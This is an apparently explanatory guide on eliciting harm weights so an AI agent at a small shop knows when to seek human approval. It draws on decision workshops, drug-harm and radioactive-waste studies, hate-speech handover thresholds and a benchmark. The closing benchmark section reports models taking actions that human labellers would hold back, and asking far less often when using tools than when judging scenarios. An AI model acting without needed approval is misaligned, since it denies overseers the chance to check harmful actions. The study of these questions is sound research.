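People may also have a moral reason for not adjusting weights to the range. Monat argues that they dislike giving a tiny weight to something they care about, and that changing the weight with the range feels like admitting that their values depend on the situation. In Monat's example, every design for a bridge is far above the safety standard, so the differences in safety hardly matter for the choice, but few people would want to be on record as giving safety a weight of 1%. The analyst can make it easier for the shop's owner to give a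 low weight by labelling it "a leak of up to 100 records" instead of "privacy".

These explanations are hard to separate, and more than one may be right. If people supplied a range of their own, an analyst could try to identify it and build the scales around it. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on an "intuitive range" and found them no better than weights for other ranges, but Monat objects that they never asked people to name the ends of that range.

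### Fixed scales with plain importance weights

Monat proposes no longer asking people to adjust their weights for range. Each person names the levels they would consider terrible and excellent, which become the ends of a global scale, and then says how important each attribute is, without reference to swings. The weights stay the same when the options change.

Monat illustrates the case for this with a buyer choosing among three cars. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other three attributes 0.1 each. The cars differ in price by only 200 dollars, but a local scale spreads their price scores across the full range from 0 to 10.

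| Car | Price (dollars) | Miles per gallon | Performance | Style | Total, no adjustment | Total, index 0.62 | Total, full adjustment | Total, global scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | 16,100 | 26 | 8 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.94 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
| Saturn | 16,000 | 23 | 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 3.47 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Cavalier | 15,900 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 7.0 | 5.07 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

Without any adjustment, the Cavalier wins easily, although it is no better than the others on anything except price. It still wins narrowly at an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting. With full adjustment the Accord wins. It also wins with the original weights on global scales, which here run from 12,000 to 20,000 dollars, from 12 to 35 miles per gallon, and from 0 to 10 for performance and style. (Monat's version of the last calculation keeps performance and style on local scales and slightly changes the weights,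 and the Accord wins by 6.07 to 4.15 and 3.90.)

Monat then had 42 students and staff at an American university weight a similar set of cars in both ways. With global scales and importance weights, all 42 ranked the Accord first and the Saturn second. With local scales and swing weights, 41 ranked the Accord first, but 6 ranked the Cavalier above the Saturn because it was $100 cheaper. A test with television sets gave a similar result, and one with electric guitars showed almost no difference. Two-thirds of those in the car experiment preferred importance weights to swing weights.

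Participants whose swing weights led to a different ranking had hardly adjusted for the range of prices. For cars, their median importance weight for price was 0.36, with about 10,000 dollars between a terrible price and an excellent one. Their median swing weight was 0.33, for a difference of 200 dollars. The other participants had lowered the weight of price to 0.11.

This supports fixing the range in advance, as the shop already does. But it doesn't show that the shop should replace swing questions with importance questions, because Monat changed the scales and the questions at the same time, so nobody answered swing questions about a global range. Monat also chose options with almost equal prices, where local scales do worst, and judged the methods by how they ranked the options. As with SMARTER, a good ranking is weak evidence about the ratio that an approval threshold depends on.

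The ratio also depends on the range the owner has in mind. Monat's participants named very different ranges, with the "terrible" price for a family car running from $22,000 to $60,000. With an importance question, the analyst can't check that the weight refers to the range the person named.

Using swing weights with global scales doesn't count the range twice in the additive model, though Monat doubts the combination on the grounds that it would. If the shop doubled the range of records to 2,000 and the owner doubled the score to 200, the harm per record would be the same as before. For an agent, the best combination is probably a global range with swing or trade-off questions about that range, but nobody seems to have tested this against Monat's method.

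### Questions that make the range harder to ignore

When a range changes, the shop can multiply the old weight by r/R, the new range divided by the old one, instead of asking again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt cite a 1977 study of nuclear waste disposal in which Otway and Edwards did this, because the experts had given weights for much larger ranges than those of the actual sites. This works only if the first weight reflected the original range. If the owner's score of 100 was a judgment about privacy in general, multiplying it by a tenth still gives the wrong weight.

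Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest dropping the word "important" and asking people to compare swings or trade-offs. Baron reports a further improvement from a 1996 study with Joshua Greene, which gave people no ranges and asked them to name two amounts that mattered equally. The shop's owner might say that leaking 30 records is as bad as 30 hours of review, so leaking one record is as bad as 60 minutes of review. With no range on the form, the owner has to think about both amounts.

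Another remedy is to ask the same person about two ranges and show them any contradiction. The analyst could ask the owner:

1. How bad are 10 hours of review, as a share of a leak of 100 records?
2. How bad is a leak of 100 records, as a share of a leak of 1,000?
3. How bad are 10 hours of review, as a share of a leak of 1,000?

The third answer should equal the first times the second. If the owner says 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the first two answers imply that one record is as bad as 60 reviewer-minutes, while the third implies that it is as bad as 12. The owner has to change at least one answer.

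Baron tested this with 63 people who compared side effects of cancer treatment, such as nausea and fatigue. In each set of three questions, one side effect also appeared at half its duration or probability, so one of the answers should have been half of another. At first the ratio was too high by 0.026 on average. A computer program then made participants adjust their answers until the three were consistent, but let them choose which ones to change. Afterwards the average error was 0.005, not significantly different from zero. People made larger changes when the correction went against their initial bias than when it went the other way, so forced consistency alone doesn't explain the improvement.

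The initial errors in that experiment were small, so it isn't clear that the method would work as well for a score that should have fallen to a tenth. Training may also help. Pöyhönen reports an experiment in which people who knew more about the method showed less bias. Anderson and Clemen, in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, recommend that people practise on unrelated problems, using values the analyst supplies, before judging their own.

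The easiest check, already used for swing weights, is to read the weights back to the owner as prices per unit, since a price per record makes sense without a range. If the owner has left the score at 100 after the export limit fell to 100 records, the analyst can say that the score now implies the shop would spend 10 hours of review, or 400 dollars at 40 dollars an hour, to stop one record from leaking. Most owners would probably notice the mistake.

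An owner who gives different reviewer-minutes per record at two ranges isn't always making a mistake. On the owner's curved value function, a leak of 100 records is a quarter as bad as a leak of 1,000, so the average record is as bad as 150 reviewer-minutes in the smaller leak and 60 in the larger. An owner who lowers the score from 100 to 25 is following that curve, while one who lowers it only to 70 is also neglecting the range. The analyst should check the curve by asking whether the owner would really spend 150 minutes of review per record to prevent a leak of 100, but only 60 per record to prevent a leak of 1,000.

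## Weighting harms in a group workshop

So far the shop's owner has supplied every weight. But the owner doesn't answer the approval requests, restart the servers or take calls from customers whose addresses have leaked, and the people who do may judge the same harms differently. In a decision conference, such people work out one set of weights together. Phillips (2017), in *An MCDA framework for evaluating and appraising government policy for psychoactive drugs*, describes it as a workshop of one to three days in which people with different views of a problem build a "just-good-enough" model, with the help of an impartial facilitator. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, helped to run three of the exercises described below. (Whether the people in the room have any right to decide for everyone else is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

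### How a decision conference works

At the shop, the group might consist of the owner, the reviewer, an engineer, the head of customer service and a customer. The facilitator has to manage both the model and the discussion, so it shouldn't be someone who already wants the agent to ask more often, or less. The session could go like this:

1. The group checks the list of harms, with the scale and range of each, and adds any that are missing.
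2. Everyone scores the swings privately.
3. The facilitator shows the scores without names. The people with the highest and lowest scores for a harm give their reasons first.
4. Everyone scores again, and the group settles on one score for each harm.
5. The facilitator puts the scores into a model on a screen, and the group changes them to see which decisions change.

Some groups score only in open discussion, without scoring privately first. *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018) describes a good example of starting in private. Assessors at the UK National Audit Office, which checks government spending, rated proposed studies alone, and the group then reviewed the studies on which their ratings differed most.

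Suppose all five people at the shop give exposed records 100, outage 60 and money loss 30, but disagree about 100 hours of reviewer time. The last column shows the expected harm of paying the 400-dollar refund from the swing weighting section, which goes wrong 2% of the time:

| Person | Score for reviewer time | Reviewer-minutes per record | Expected harm of the refund (reviewer-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
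| Customer | 5 | 120 | 14.4 |
| Engineer | 8 | 75 | 9.0 |
| Owner | 10 | 60 | 7.2 |
| Head of customer service | 12 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Reviewer | 40 | 15 | 1.8 |

Everyone except the reviewer thinks the agent should ask before paying the refund, because a review takes 3 minutes. The reviewer explains that nobody answers complaints during the hours spent on approval requests. The others had considered only wages. In the second round, the five scores range from 8 to 20, with a median of 15.

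The group's scores for reviewer time still differ by a factor of 2.5, but the agent should ask about the refund and the file of 50 customer records at any score in that range. Only the price update is in doubt. The agent should ask about it if reviewer time scores below about 13, which the group can see by moving the score up and down on the screen. The group can then spend the rest of the session on that question.

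Montibeller warns that people may bias their weights to favour an option they already like, and this is easier once the screen shows them which score produces which rule. An engineer who is tired of waiting for approvals could keep raising the score for reviewer time until the requests disappear. This is a good reason to collect scores privately before anyone sees the model, and to ask people why they changed a score afterwards.

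The list of harms can also change during the session. Montibeller facilitated a two-day conference for the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, where international experts ranked types of dry food, such as cereals and nuts, by the impact of the microbes they can carry. The experts started with two criteria, international trade and the burden of disease. They then typed causes and consequences into a shared diagram and used it to add two more criteria: how people eat the food (for example, how much of it goes to toddlers and the elderly) and how producers make it (for example, whether any step kills the microbes).

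A shop that expected to discuss only leaks, outages and financial losses might learn from its customer that a false accusation of fraud is worse than any of them. Adding a harm late takes little work, because the group has to score only one more swing and the ratios between the other harms stay the same.

### The UK drug harms workshop

In 2007 the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and his colleagues published a ranking of drugs that gave nine kinds of harm equal weight. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a second attempt, which did use weights. In June 2010 the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a group of experts outside government, met for one day with two other specialists and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria.

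A government advisory council had drawn up the 16 criteria the year before. Nine covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and the loss of a job or home. Seven covered harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost. On each criterion, the group gave 100 to the most harmful drug and scored the others in proportion, with 0 for no harm. Scoring 20 drugs this way took 320 scores, so an eight-hour day would have left at most a minute and a half for each.

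The group then set the weights by swing weighting. For each criterion, the facilitator asked how big the difference was between no harm and the most harmful drug, and how much the members cared about that difference. The members first compared criteria within clusters of similar ones. Among physical harms to users, they gave 100 to drug-related mortality, which includes deaths from lung cancer and road accidents, and 80 to drug-specific mortality, which is how easily the drug itself kills. They then compared the top criteria from each cluster, and a computer scaled all the weights to add up to 100, which left drug-related mortality with 6.4 and drug-specific mortality with 5.1. The four largest weights were for harms to others: economic cost (12.8), injury (11.5), crime (10.2) and family adversities (8.9). The nine harms to users got a total of 46, and the seven harms to others got 54.

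Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Of alcohol's 72 points, 46 came from harm to others, against 21 for heroin and 17 for crack. Dividing these part scores by the weights gives each drug's average score for each type of harm, from which anyone can work out the totals under other weights:

| Weight on harm to others | Alcohol | Heroin | Crack cocaine |
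|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85 | 39 | 31 |
| 54% (the group's weight) | 72 | 55 | 54 |
| 30% | 65 | 63 | 66 |
| 0% | 57 | 74 | 80 |

Alcohol ranks first because the group cared about harm to others, and someone who cared only about users would put heroin and crack well ahead of it. But Nutt and colleagues found that crack takes first place only when the weight on harm to users rises from 46% to nearly 70%, and heroin only when the weight on either kind of mortality rises by more than 15 points. They conclude that the model is very stable, but concede that the weights, unlike some of the scores, cannot be checked against data.

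### Objections to a single harm score

Changing the weights does not test how the group built the scores. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, object that the study measured harm to users per person, but harm to others mostly for the whole country. They point out that Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 users of GHB, a sedative, yet both drugs scored 37 for harm to users, and their total scores were 26 for tobacco and 19 for GHB. Hardly anyone would believe that smoking does only a third more harm to society than GHB. Caulkins and colleagues call hiding the number of users in this way "analytical malpractice".

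The shop's group could make the same mistake if some members pictured one leak and others a year of leaks. The approval rule needs the harm of one action and the time of one review, so each scale on the form should be labeled "per action" or "per review".

Another objection is that the additive model, which takes a weighted sum of harms, misses how they interact. Caulkins and colleagues point out that a substance that causes dependence but no other harm would be like water, and a deadly one that nobody wants to take would be like arsenic. Neither is much of a problem for society, but a drug that is both harmful and addictive is a serious one.

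They also argue that a drug's harm depends on the law as well as on its chemistry. For example, small illegal laboratories that make methamphetamine pollute their surroundings, and legal production would end this. Governments therefore need to know how much harm would change under a different policy, which a ranking of drugs doesn't measure. The approval rule is less open to this objection because it compares two policies for the same action, asking and not asking.

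Finally, Caulkins and colleagues say weights are value judgments, which the public cannot simply leave to scientists. Giving one kind of death 80% of the weight of another expresses how much the deaths matter, not how many there are. The researchers would rather give policymakers a table with a row for each drug under each policy, a column for each kind of harm, and no totals.

Nutt replied that the 2007 model "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful", and that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to one point on a scale when they put it in a legal class. Caulkins and colleagues answered that the need for a simple method doesn't make an unsound one acceptable. Medical Xpress also reports that Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall supported Nutt and thought that even flawed harm scales would greatly improve drug policies that ignored the evidence.

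Nutt's argument is stronger for an agent than for drug policy. A minister can read a table of separate harms and decide, but software that chooses between asking and acting a hundred times a day needs a number or a fixed rule. The objection about units still stands, though, because a single number can be built from consistent units.

Broman et al. (2025) describe a later American group that did take the number of users into account. At a two-day conference in July 2024, 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria, having added withdrawal and legal consequences to the British list. Some participants wanted to score the harm to each user and the number of users separately. Phillips, the facilitator, said that earlier groups had considered both together. But Nutt and colleagues describe their criteria for users as showing "the extent of individual harm". So it isn't clear whether the members of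 the 2010 group considered the number of users when they scored those criteria, and a written definition would have settled it.

Fentanyl came first in the American ranking with 90 points, and alcohol was fifth with 73. For the drugs that both groups scored, the totals had a correlation of 0.87. Phillips reports a correlation of 0.993 between the British results and those of a European group in 2013, and takes this as evidence that such judgments are reliable and valid. It is good evidence that similar experts using the same method will produce similar rankings, but weaker evidence that the rankings are right. Phillips wonders whether a later group, which favoured strictly regulated legal markets for drugs, had a "reformist bias".

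Totals can also correlate highly when the weights behind them differ greatly. The British group gave economic cost 2.5 times the weight of drug-specific mortality, while the American group weighted them equally. Some of this difference is probably justified, because the American list included fentanyl, which makes the swing in drug-specific mortality larger. But changing the ratio between two weights by a factor of 2.5 would move an approval threshold by the same factor.

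### The radioactive waste committee

In both drug workshops, the same people gave the scores and the weights. The UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) gave the two jobs to different people. The government set up the committee in 2003, after decades of failed attempts to find a permanent place for the country's most radioactive waste. Its members included an economist as chair, nuclear consultants, academics and a former chair of Greenpeace UK. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) explains that the main choice was between burying the waste deep underground and keeping it in stores that people would have to guard and rebuild.

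In workshops in December 2005, specialists scored 14 versions of the options on 27 detailed criteria, grouped under 11 headings such as security and worker safety. The committee members then set the weights in meetings open to the public, with Phillips guiding them through the swing questions.

Before that, the committee had asked the public what mattered most. Four citizens' panels of 12 to 16 people met over weekends, 1,305 pupils took part through their schools, and several thousand people held their own discussions using a printed guide. The committee also held a forum for national organisations and eight round tables for people near nuclear sites. The committee members had these views to consult when they set the weights but were not bound by them.

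The panels, schools and discussion groups judged how important each heading was, while the members judged how much the swing under each heading mattered. Local jobs and other social and economic effects got a weight of only 0.9%, because nobody had chosen a site yet and the options hardly differed on them. The committee said this didn't make such effects unimportant. A comparison of public opinion with expert weights has to allow for the two groups having judged different things, or a correct adjustment for the range will look like disregard for the public's views.

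The members used the public's views again to test the model. They collected the highest and lowest weights that each type of participant favoured and ran the model with those. The hardest test used weights and scores that reflected the concerns of environmental organisations:

| Criterion | Committee's weight (%) | Weight in the environmental test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety, first 300 years | 23.3 | 15.6 |
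| Security | 23.3 | 15.6 |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Flexibility | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| Worker safety | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Environment | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Amenity | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Social and economic effects | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The test also lowered underground disposal's scores for flexibility and for sparing future generations a burden. Disposal still ranked first, but only slightly ahead of underground stores at existing sites. With the specialists' original scores, storage would have ranked above disposal only if flexibility had received at least about 35% of the total weight.

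In July 2006 the committee recommended underground disposal, with secure storage until a site was ready. The recommendation drew on both the model and a second assessment, in which the members compared the options as a whole, without scores. They then looked at where the two assessments disagreed. A repository that stayed open for some time scored slightly higher in the model, because the specialists thought it more flexible. Most members doubted that anyone would ever take waste out again, and many thought the choice could wait for talks with the communities that might host the site. Espejo (2006), in *Public and Stakeholders Engagement in the Decision-processes*, quotes the independent evaluator's view that the comparison without scores, if anything, "dominated".

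The weighted total also left out long-term safety and cost. The model covered only 300 years, the longest period for which the members thought storage was realistic, so they had to judge separately whether buried waste would stay safe for much longer. They excluded cost because the estimates were so uncertain, and tested its effect afterwards.

It's hard to say, then, how much the weights contributed. They probably mattered most by showing the members which disagreements could change the ranking.

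The Royal Society (2006), Britain's national academy of science, complained that it had only five weeks to comment on the specialists' scores, and that readers could not always tell whether a range of scores meant scientific uncertainty or disagreement between specialists. It also found that a short summary of the scores could make underground disposal look unsafe in the near term, when the low score reflected only the road miles needed to bring in materials. Dietz and Morton (2009), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, think that explicit probabilities would have made the main uncertainties easier to discuss. Morton was one of the consultants who facilitated the model. Espejo reports that few environmental organisations took part in the scoring, and that one participant with a long interest in the subject felt "disempowered" by a process that gathered local views from so many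 places.

### What discussion does to the scores

People in a group tend to move towards the middle. Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, uses a formula from social psychology to predict where a group will end up from its members' private scores. The influence of member k is proportional to

Σ e^(−|vₖ − vₗ|),

where vₖ is that member's score and the sum runs over every other member l. Someone whose score is close to several others therefore has a lot of influence, and someone far from everybody has almost none. Pape cites several experiments that support the formula.

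In the shop's first round, the scores for reviewer time were 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40. The formula gives the owner, at 10, about 40% of the influence and the reviewer, at 40, almost none, and it predicts a group score of 9.4. The exact shares depend on the scale (the reviewer would have about 2% if everyone had scored out of 10 instead of 100), but the reviewer has little influence either way. The people at the extremes should speak first because they may know something the others don't. In this case, only the reviewer knew what the reviews displaced.

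Pape says the formula doesn't apply when an outlier can win by showing that their answer is correct, by having authority over the others, or by being the recognised expert. Only the first is clearly a good reason for a group to change its answer. At the shop, the owner could pull everyone's score to 10 by speaking first, so the owner should speak last and the first scores should be anonymous.

Showing the group an average also strongly affects its choices. In a workshop at the National Audit Office, participants saw the median of their private scores before discussing each option, and they chose exactly that number for 31 of 35 options. Pape puts this down to anchoring. The median may also have been a sensible compromise, but discussion adds little if the group nearly always keeps the number it started with. The facilitator should show the spread of scores first and mention the median only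 if the group gets stuck.

Broman et al. used the median more sparingly. Phillips suggested it whenever the participants' scores for a drug were within 5 points of the middle after debate, because differences of that size don't affect the overall results. This shortcut would be a mistake for weights. If one person gives reviewer time a weight of 5 and another gives it 10, they are only 5 points apart, but the first equates a leaked record with 120 minutes of reviewer time and the second with 60.

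Discussion can also strengthen whatever the majority already thought, an effect Montibeller describes as group polarization. If the shop invited four security engineers and one reviewer, the group would probably leave with a higher weight on leaks than its members arrived with. Some members may also go along with the majority to avoid an argument, or assume that everyone agrees when nobody has asked. Most of this research concerns forecasts and team decisions in general, so the size of these effects on harm weights is uncertain. The obvious precaution is to invite people who are likely to disagree.

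Working in a group helps because members catch each other's mistakes, know different things, and are more likely to accept a rule they helped to make. Nutt and colleagues say that scores often changed as participants described their different experiences. But they report one set of weights for the whole group, so a reader can't tell how far apart the members were.

### Keeping a record of disagreement

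The shop should save each person's first and last scores and their reasons, even after the group has agreed on a number. It should also note whether each disagreement is about how often a harm happens or how bad it is. If the engineer and the owner disagree about how often the agent misdirects files, they can settle it by checking the logs, but more data may not help if they disagree about how bad a misdirected file is.

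Then the shop can run the model with each person's scores, as the waste committee did with its tests, and write down which actions change. For the second round above, the note could read, "The five of us disagree about price updates. The agent asks if reviewer time scores under 13. We chose 15, so it doesn't ask. Two of us would have preferred that it did." This note will be more useful than the number 15 to anyone who later has to explain a botched price update.

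A record also makes it harder to change the weights quietly. Montibeller describes a tool for ranking threats to animal health at the UK's environment department. The policymakers' swing weights for four kinds of impact clearly differed, with public health the heaviest, but the final tool gave each kind 25% because different weights would have been hard to defend politically. If the shop did the same with its four harms, one leaked record would be worth 6 reviewer-minutes instead of the 40 implied by the group's score of 15. An agent that misdirects 0.5% of its customer files would then send them without asking for approval.

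### A shorter version for a firm with an agent

Few firms need the whole procedure. Broman et al. paid their facilitator 10,000 dollars, which would buy the shop 5,000 three-minute reviews at 40 dollars an hour. The shop has four harms and needs only three ratios, so a one-morning workshop should be enough. Someone who doesn't work with the agent, such as the accountant, could run it. A hospital or a bank would have more reason to hire a specialist and take two days, because its agents can do much more damage.

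The shop should keep the private scoring, the explanations from the people with the highest and lowest scores, and the model displayed on a screen, since all three take little effort. It should also copy the waste committee's division of labour by having engineers supply the error rates and review times from the logs beforehand, so that the group can spend its time on the weights.

A small version of the committee's comparison without scores is worth keeping. The facilitator could show the group 20 recent actions and ask which ones the agent should have sent for approval, before showing what the weights imply. If the group picks a newsletter that the agent could send without approval under the weights, then either the list of harms is incomplete or the group is being too cautious about newsletters.

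The shop needs a new session when the old judgments no longer fit. This would happen if:

- the agent gets a tool that can cause a new kind of harm, for example if it starts writing to customers;
- the same harm becomes more serious, for example if the shop begins to sell medicines, so that a leaked order history tells strangers about someone's illness;
- the reviewer's time becomes much scarcer or more plentiful;
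- a real incident turns out far worse, or far milder, than the group had imagined.

Other changes need only arithmetic. A new language model with a different error rate changes p, and a better review screen changes R, but neither changes how bad a leak is. With reviewer time at 15, a botched price update is as bad as 2,640 reviewer-minutes, so the agent should ask whenever its error rate is above about 0.11%. If the logs show that the rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2%, the agent can start asking the same day, without a meeting.

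## Using people's error costs to decide when a human takes over

Weights from a workshop take effect only when software uses them to choose between acting and asking. Researchers first tried this with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. A classifier can pass an item to a person when its confidence is low, much as an agent asks for approval.

The main classifier studies date from 2019 to 2023. Most work since then has been on agents, and it usually records which actions people want to approve but not how bad they think the errors are.

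### Rating the decisions of a hate speech filter

*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 136 crowd workers after a pilot with 24. Each person judged 40 real tweets, half of them hateful, presented as posts on an invented social network that filters hate speech automatically. For each tweet, the survey described one of five outcomes. The filter could be right or wrong about a hateful post or a harmless one, or it could pass the post to a moderator, who would check it within 24 hours while it stayed visible.

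Half the participants used magnitude estimation, a method that psychologists developed for judging things like the loudness of sounds. The participant says whether they agree with the decision, then writes any positive number for how strongly. A decision they object to twice as much should get twice the number, and the scale has no upper limit. The researchers put a minus sign on disagreement, divided each person's numbers by that person's largest one and multiplied by 100. They then took the median for each tweet and averaged the medians for each outcome:

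| Outcome | Value | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful post flagged (true positive) | 18.15 | 0.07 |
| Harmless post left alone (true negative) | 36.32 | 0.10 |
| Harmless post flagged (false positive) | −16.69 | 0.39 |
| Hateful post missed (false negative) | −28.08 | 0.92 |
| Post handed to a moderator | −4.82 | −0.31 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For all outcomes together, alpha was 0.78, compared with 0.44 for the other half of the participants, who used a scale from 1 to 100. The raters agreed closely about missed hate speech, but they agreed less than chance would predict about handover.

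The filter should decide by itself when the expected value of doing so is higher than the value of handing over. If q is the probability that a "not hateful" decision is right, the condition is

36.32q − 28.08(1 − q) > −4.82,

which holds whenever q is above 0.36. For "hateful" decisions, q must be above 0.34. A classifier with two labels picks the likelier one, so its stated confidence is never below 0.5 and nothing goes to a moderator. Lammerts and colleagues found almost the same when they applied the values to three classifiers. The best policy was to hand over nothing, except that one classifier handed over 4% of posts from a dataset it had not been trained on.

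They then set the value of correct decisions to zero, arguing that a platform should concentrate on preventing harm. The filter now hands "not hateful" decisions to a human when q is below 0.83 and "hateful" ones when it is below 0.71. On familiar data, the three classifiers handed over 20% to 32% of posts, and their accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to about 93%. On the new data, they handed over at least 98%. The classifiers were right about only 63% of those posts and often gave high confidence to wrong answers, so a confidence threshold could not separate correct decisions from wrong ones.

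The result changes so much because the calculation gives the filter up to 36 points for a correct decision but gives the moderator nothing for one. If a moderator who is always right earned the same credit, the filter would have to hand over any decision with a q below about 0.9, which would send more posts to moderators. Some raters may already have included the moderator's decision in their rating of handover, in which case this credit would count it twice. The approval rule avoids the unequal credit because a correct action brings the same benefit whether or not someone checked it first.

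The threshold also depends on the handover value, which the raters agreed about least. With correct decisions at zero, changing that value from −4.82 to −2 would raise the threshold for "not hateful" decisions to 0.93, and changing it to −10 would lower the threshold to 0.64. Part of the disagreement may come from the question, since a 24-hour wait does no damage if the post is a joke about a hangover but can do a lot if it is a threat. The raters were social media users, who don't pay the moderators, so the shop would have to add the cost of the reviewer's time.

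The paper contradicts itself on which error users mind more. In the introduction and discussion, Lammerts and colleagues write that users would rather put up with hate speech than see a harmless post flagged. Their table has the opposite order, with −28.08 for missed hate speech and −16.69 for a wrongly flagged post, and so does the 1 to 100 scale. Anyone who reuses the study should follow the table, because swapping the two values would also swap the thresholds of 0.83 and 0.71. The order may also depend on the penalty, since a flagged post in the survey only moved down the feed. Users might mind a wrongly flagged post more if the platform deleted it.

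### Inferring error costs from choices

Metric elicitation infers how bad people consider each type of error from their choices between pairs of classifiers, so they don't have to give numbers as they do in magnitude estimation. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians et al., 2019) introduced the method, using cancer diagnosis as the example.

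Suppose a program gives each patient a probability of cancer and raises an alarm above some threshold. A low threshold misses few cancers but causes many false alarms. If a missed cancer is m times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + m), so a doctor who prefers a threshold of 0.2 must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor sees only how many errors of each kind two programs make per 100 patients and says which program they would rather use, so they don't need to know about the thresholds or the formula.

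The method assumes that the doctor has a fixed ratio in mind. In that case, programs get steadily better in the doctor's eyes as the threshold approaches the best one from either side, and a binary search can find the peak:

1. Take the range of thresholds from 0 to 1 and mark five points: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Ask the doctor to compare the programs at each pair of neighbouring points, which takes four questions.
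3. Keep the half of the range around the favourite. If the doctor prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, keep 0 to 0.5. If they like 0.5 best, keep 0.25 to 0.75.
4. Mark five points in the new range and repeat until it is narrower than 0.05. The middle of the last range is the answer.

This takes five rounds, or 20 questions. For a doctor who thinks a missed cancer is six times as bad as a false alarm, the ranges would be 0 to 0.5, 0 to 0.25, 0.063 to 0.188, 0.125 to 0.188 and 0.125 to 0.156. The midpoint of the last range is 0.141, which gives a ratio of 6.1.

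Later theoretical papers extended the method to more than two categories and to fairness between groups, but nobody reported trying it on people until Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. They ran the search with ten people aged 25 to 28, using programs trained on breast tumour data. Six people had ratios of 6 or 7, two had ratios of about 2, and two had a ratio of 31. In interviews afterwards, all ten knew that missing a cancer was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse, which is a good reason to ask people about choices instead of asking for the ratio directly.

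Unlike most weighting studies, this one also tested whether the inferred costs predicted new choices. After the search, each person compared 15 more pairs of programs, chosen at random. The costs predicted 73% to 100% of each person's choices, with an average of 91%. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Ali and colleagues had no other method to compare it with. Many random pairs are also easy to choose between. Almost anyone would reject a program that misses half of all cancers, so quite inaccurate costs could pass the test.

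The shop could ask the same kind of question about two settings of its agent. With the first, the reviewer spends 40 hours a month on requests and one file of 50 records goes to the wrong address. With the second, the reviewer spends 10 hours and two such files do. An owner who prefers the first setting thinks that preventing one misdirected file is worth at least 30 hours of review, so misdirecting one record is at least as bad as using 36 minutes of the reviewer's time.

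The same search would not work, however, because its five rounds can't produce an answer below 0.016, which corresponds to a ratio of 63, and the shop's threshold for customer files is 0.001. The search should move through powers of ten (10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%) before it narrows.

### Labels without costs: DelegationBench

Tests of agents usually have people label each action with the right response. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and an action the agent proposes. In one, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes to delete a thumbnail permanently. Three computer science students independently chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

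All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, and two of the three agreed in another 70. The majority label was "act" for 69 scenarios, "ask for permission" for 71, "ask for a missing fact" for 8 and "refuse" for 1. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 for whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 for the exact response. This is moderate agreement among three people with similar training, and Pochampally treats the labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

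Ten language models then judged every scenario five times. They matched the majority label in 51% to 73% of cases, but they made different mistakes. The next table shows the four models that no other model beat on both kinds of error. Pochampally notes that which of the four is best depends on how much worse one error is than the other, and adds, "We do not estimate that cost."

The last three columns fill in that cost with three possible ratios. They count the errors on the 80 scenarios where the students would hold back and the 69 where they would act, in units of one needless question:

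| Model | Acts when students would not | Holds back when students would act | Cost if a wrong action equals 0.1 questions | 0.5 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% | 17.8 | 35.3 | 452 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% | **16.7** | 28.4 | 306 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% | 18.2 | **26.3** | 219 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% | 21.6 | 28.1 | **182** |

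Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has the lowest error cost whenever an unwanted action is at least as bad as a needless question, and most owners would probably agree that it is. But with a single ratio between the two errors, a deleted thumbnail counts as much as a deleted thesis. The benchmark includes 12 pairs of scenarios designed to differ only in what is at stake, and Flash-Lite acted equally often in both halves of every pair. If each harm had its own weight, Flash-Lite's errors in the high-stakes scenarios would count for much more, and it might lose its lead.

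A poor rule can also reach high agreement with the students. Pochampally wrote a three-line program that looks for risky words, such as words about deletion. It matched the majority label in 69% of cases, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs that differed in one relevant feature.

The models were also more cautious when judging actions than when taking them. In a second test, they had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools and could stop to ask the user at any point. All ten asked less often than they had when judging the same scenarios, and Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways (for example, nothing in the second mentioned permission). The shop should therefore measure what its agent does with tools and not rely on its answers about hypothetical actions.

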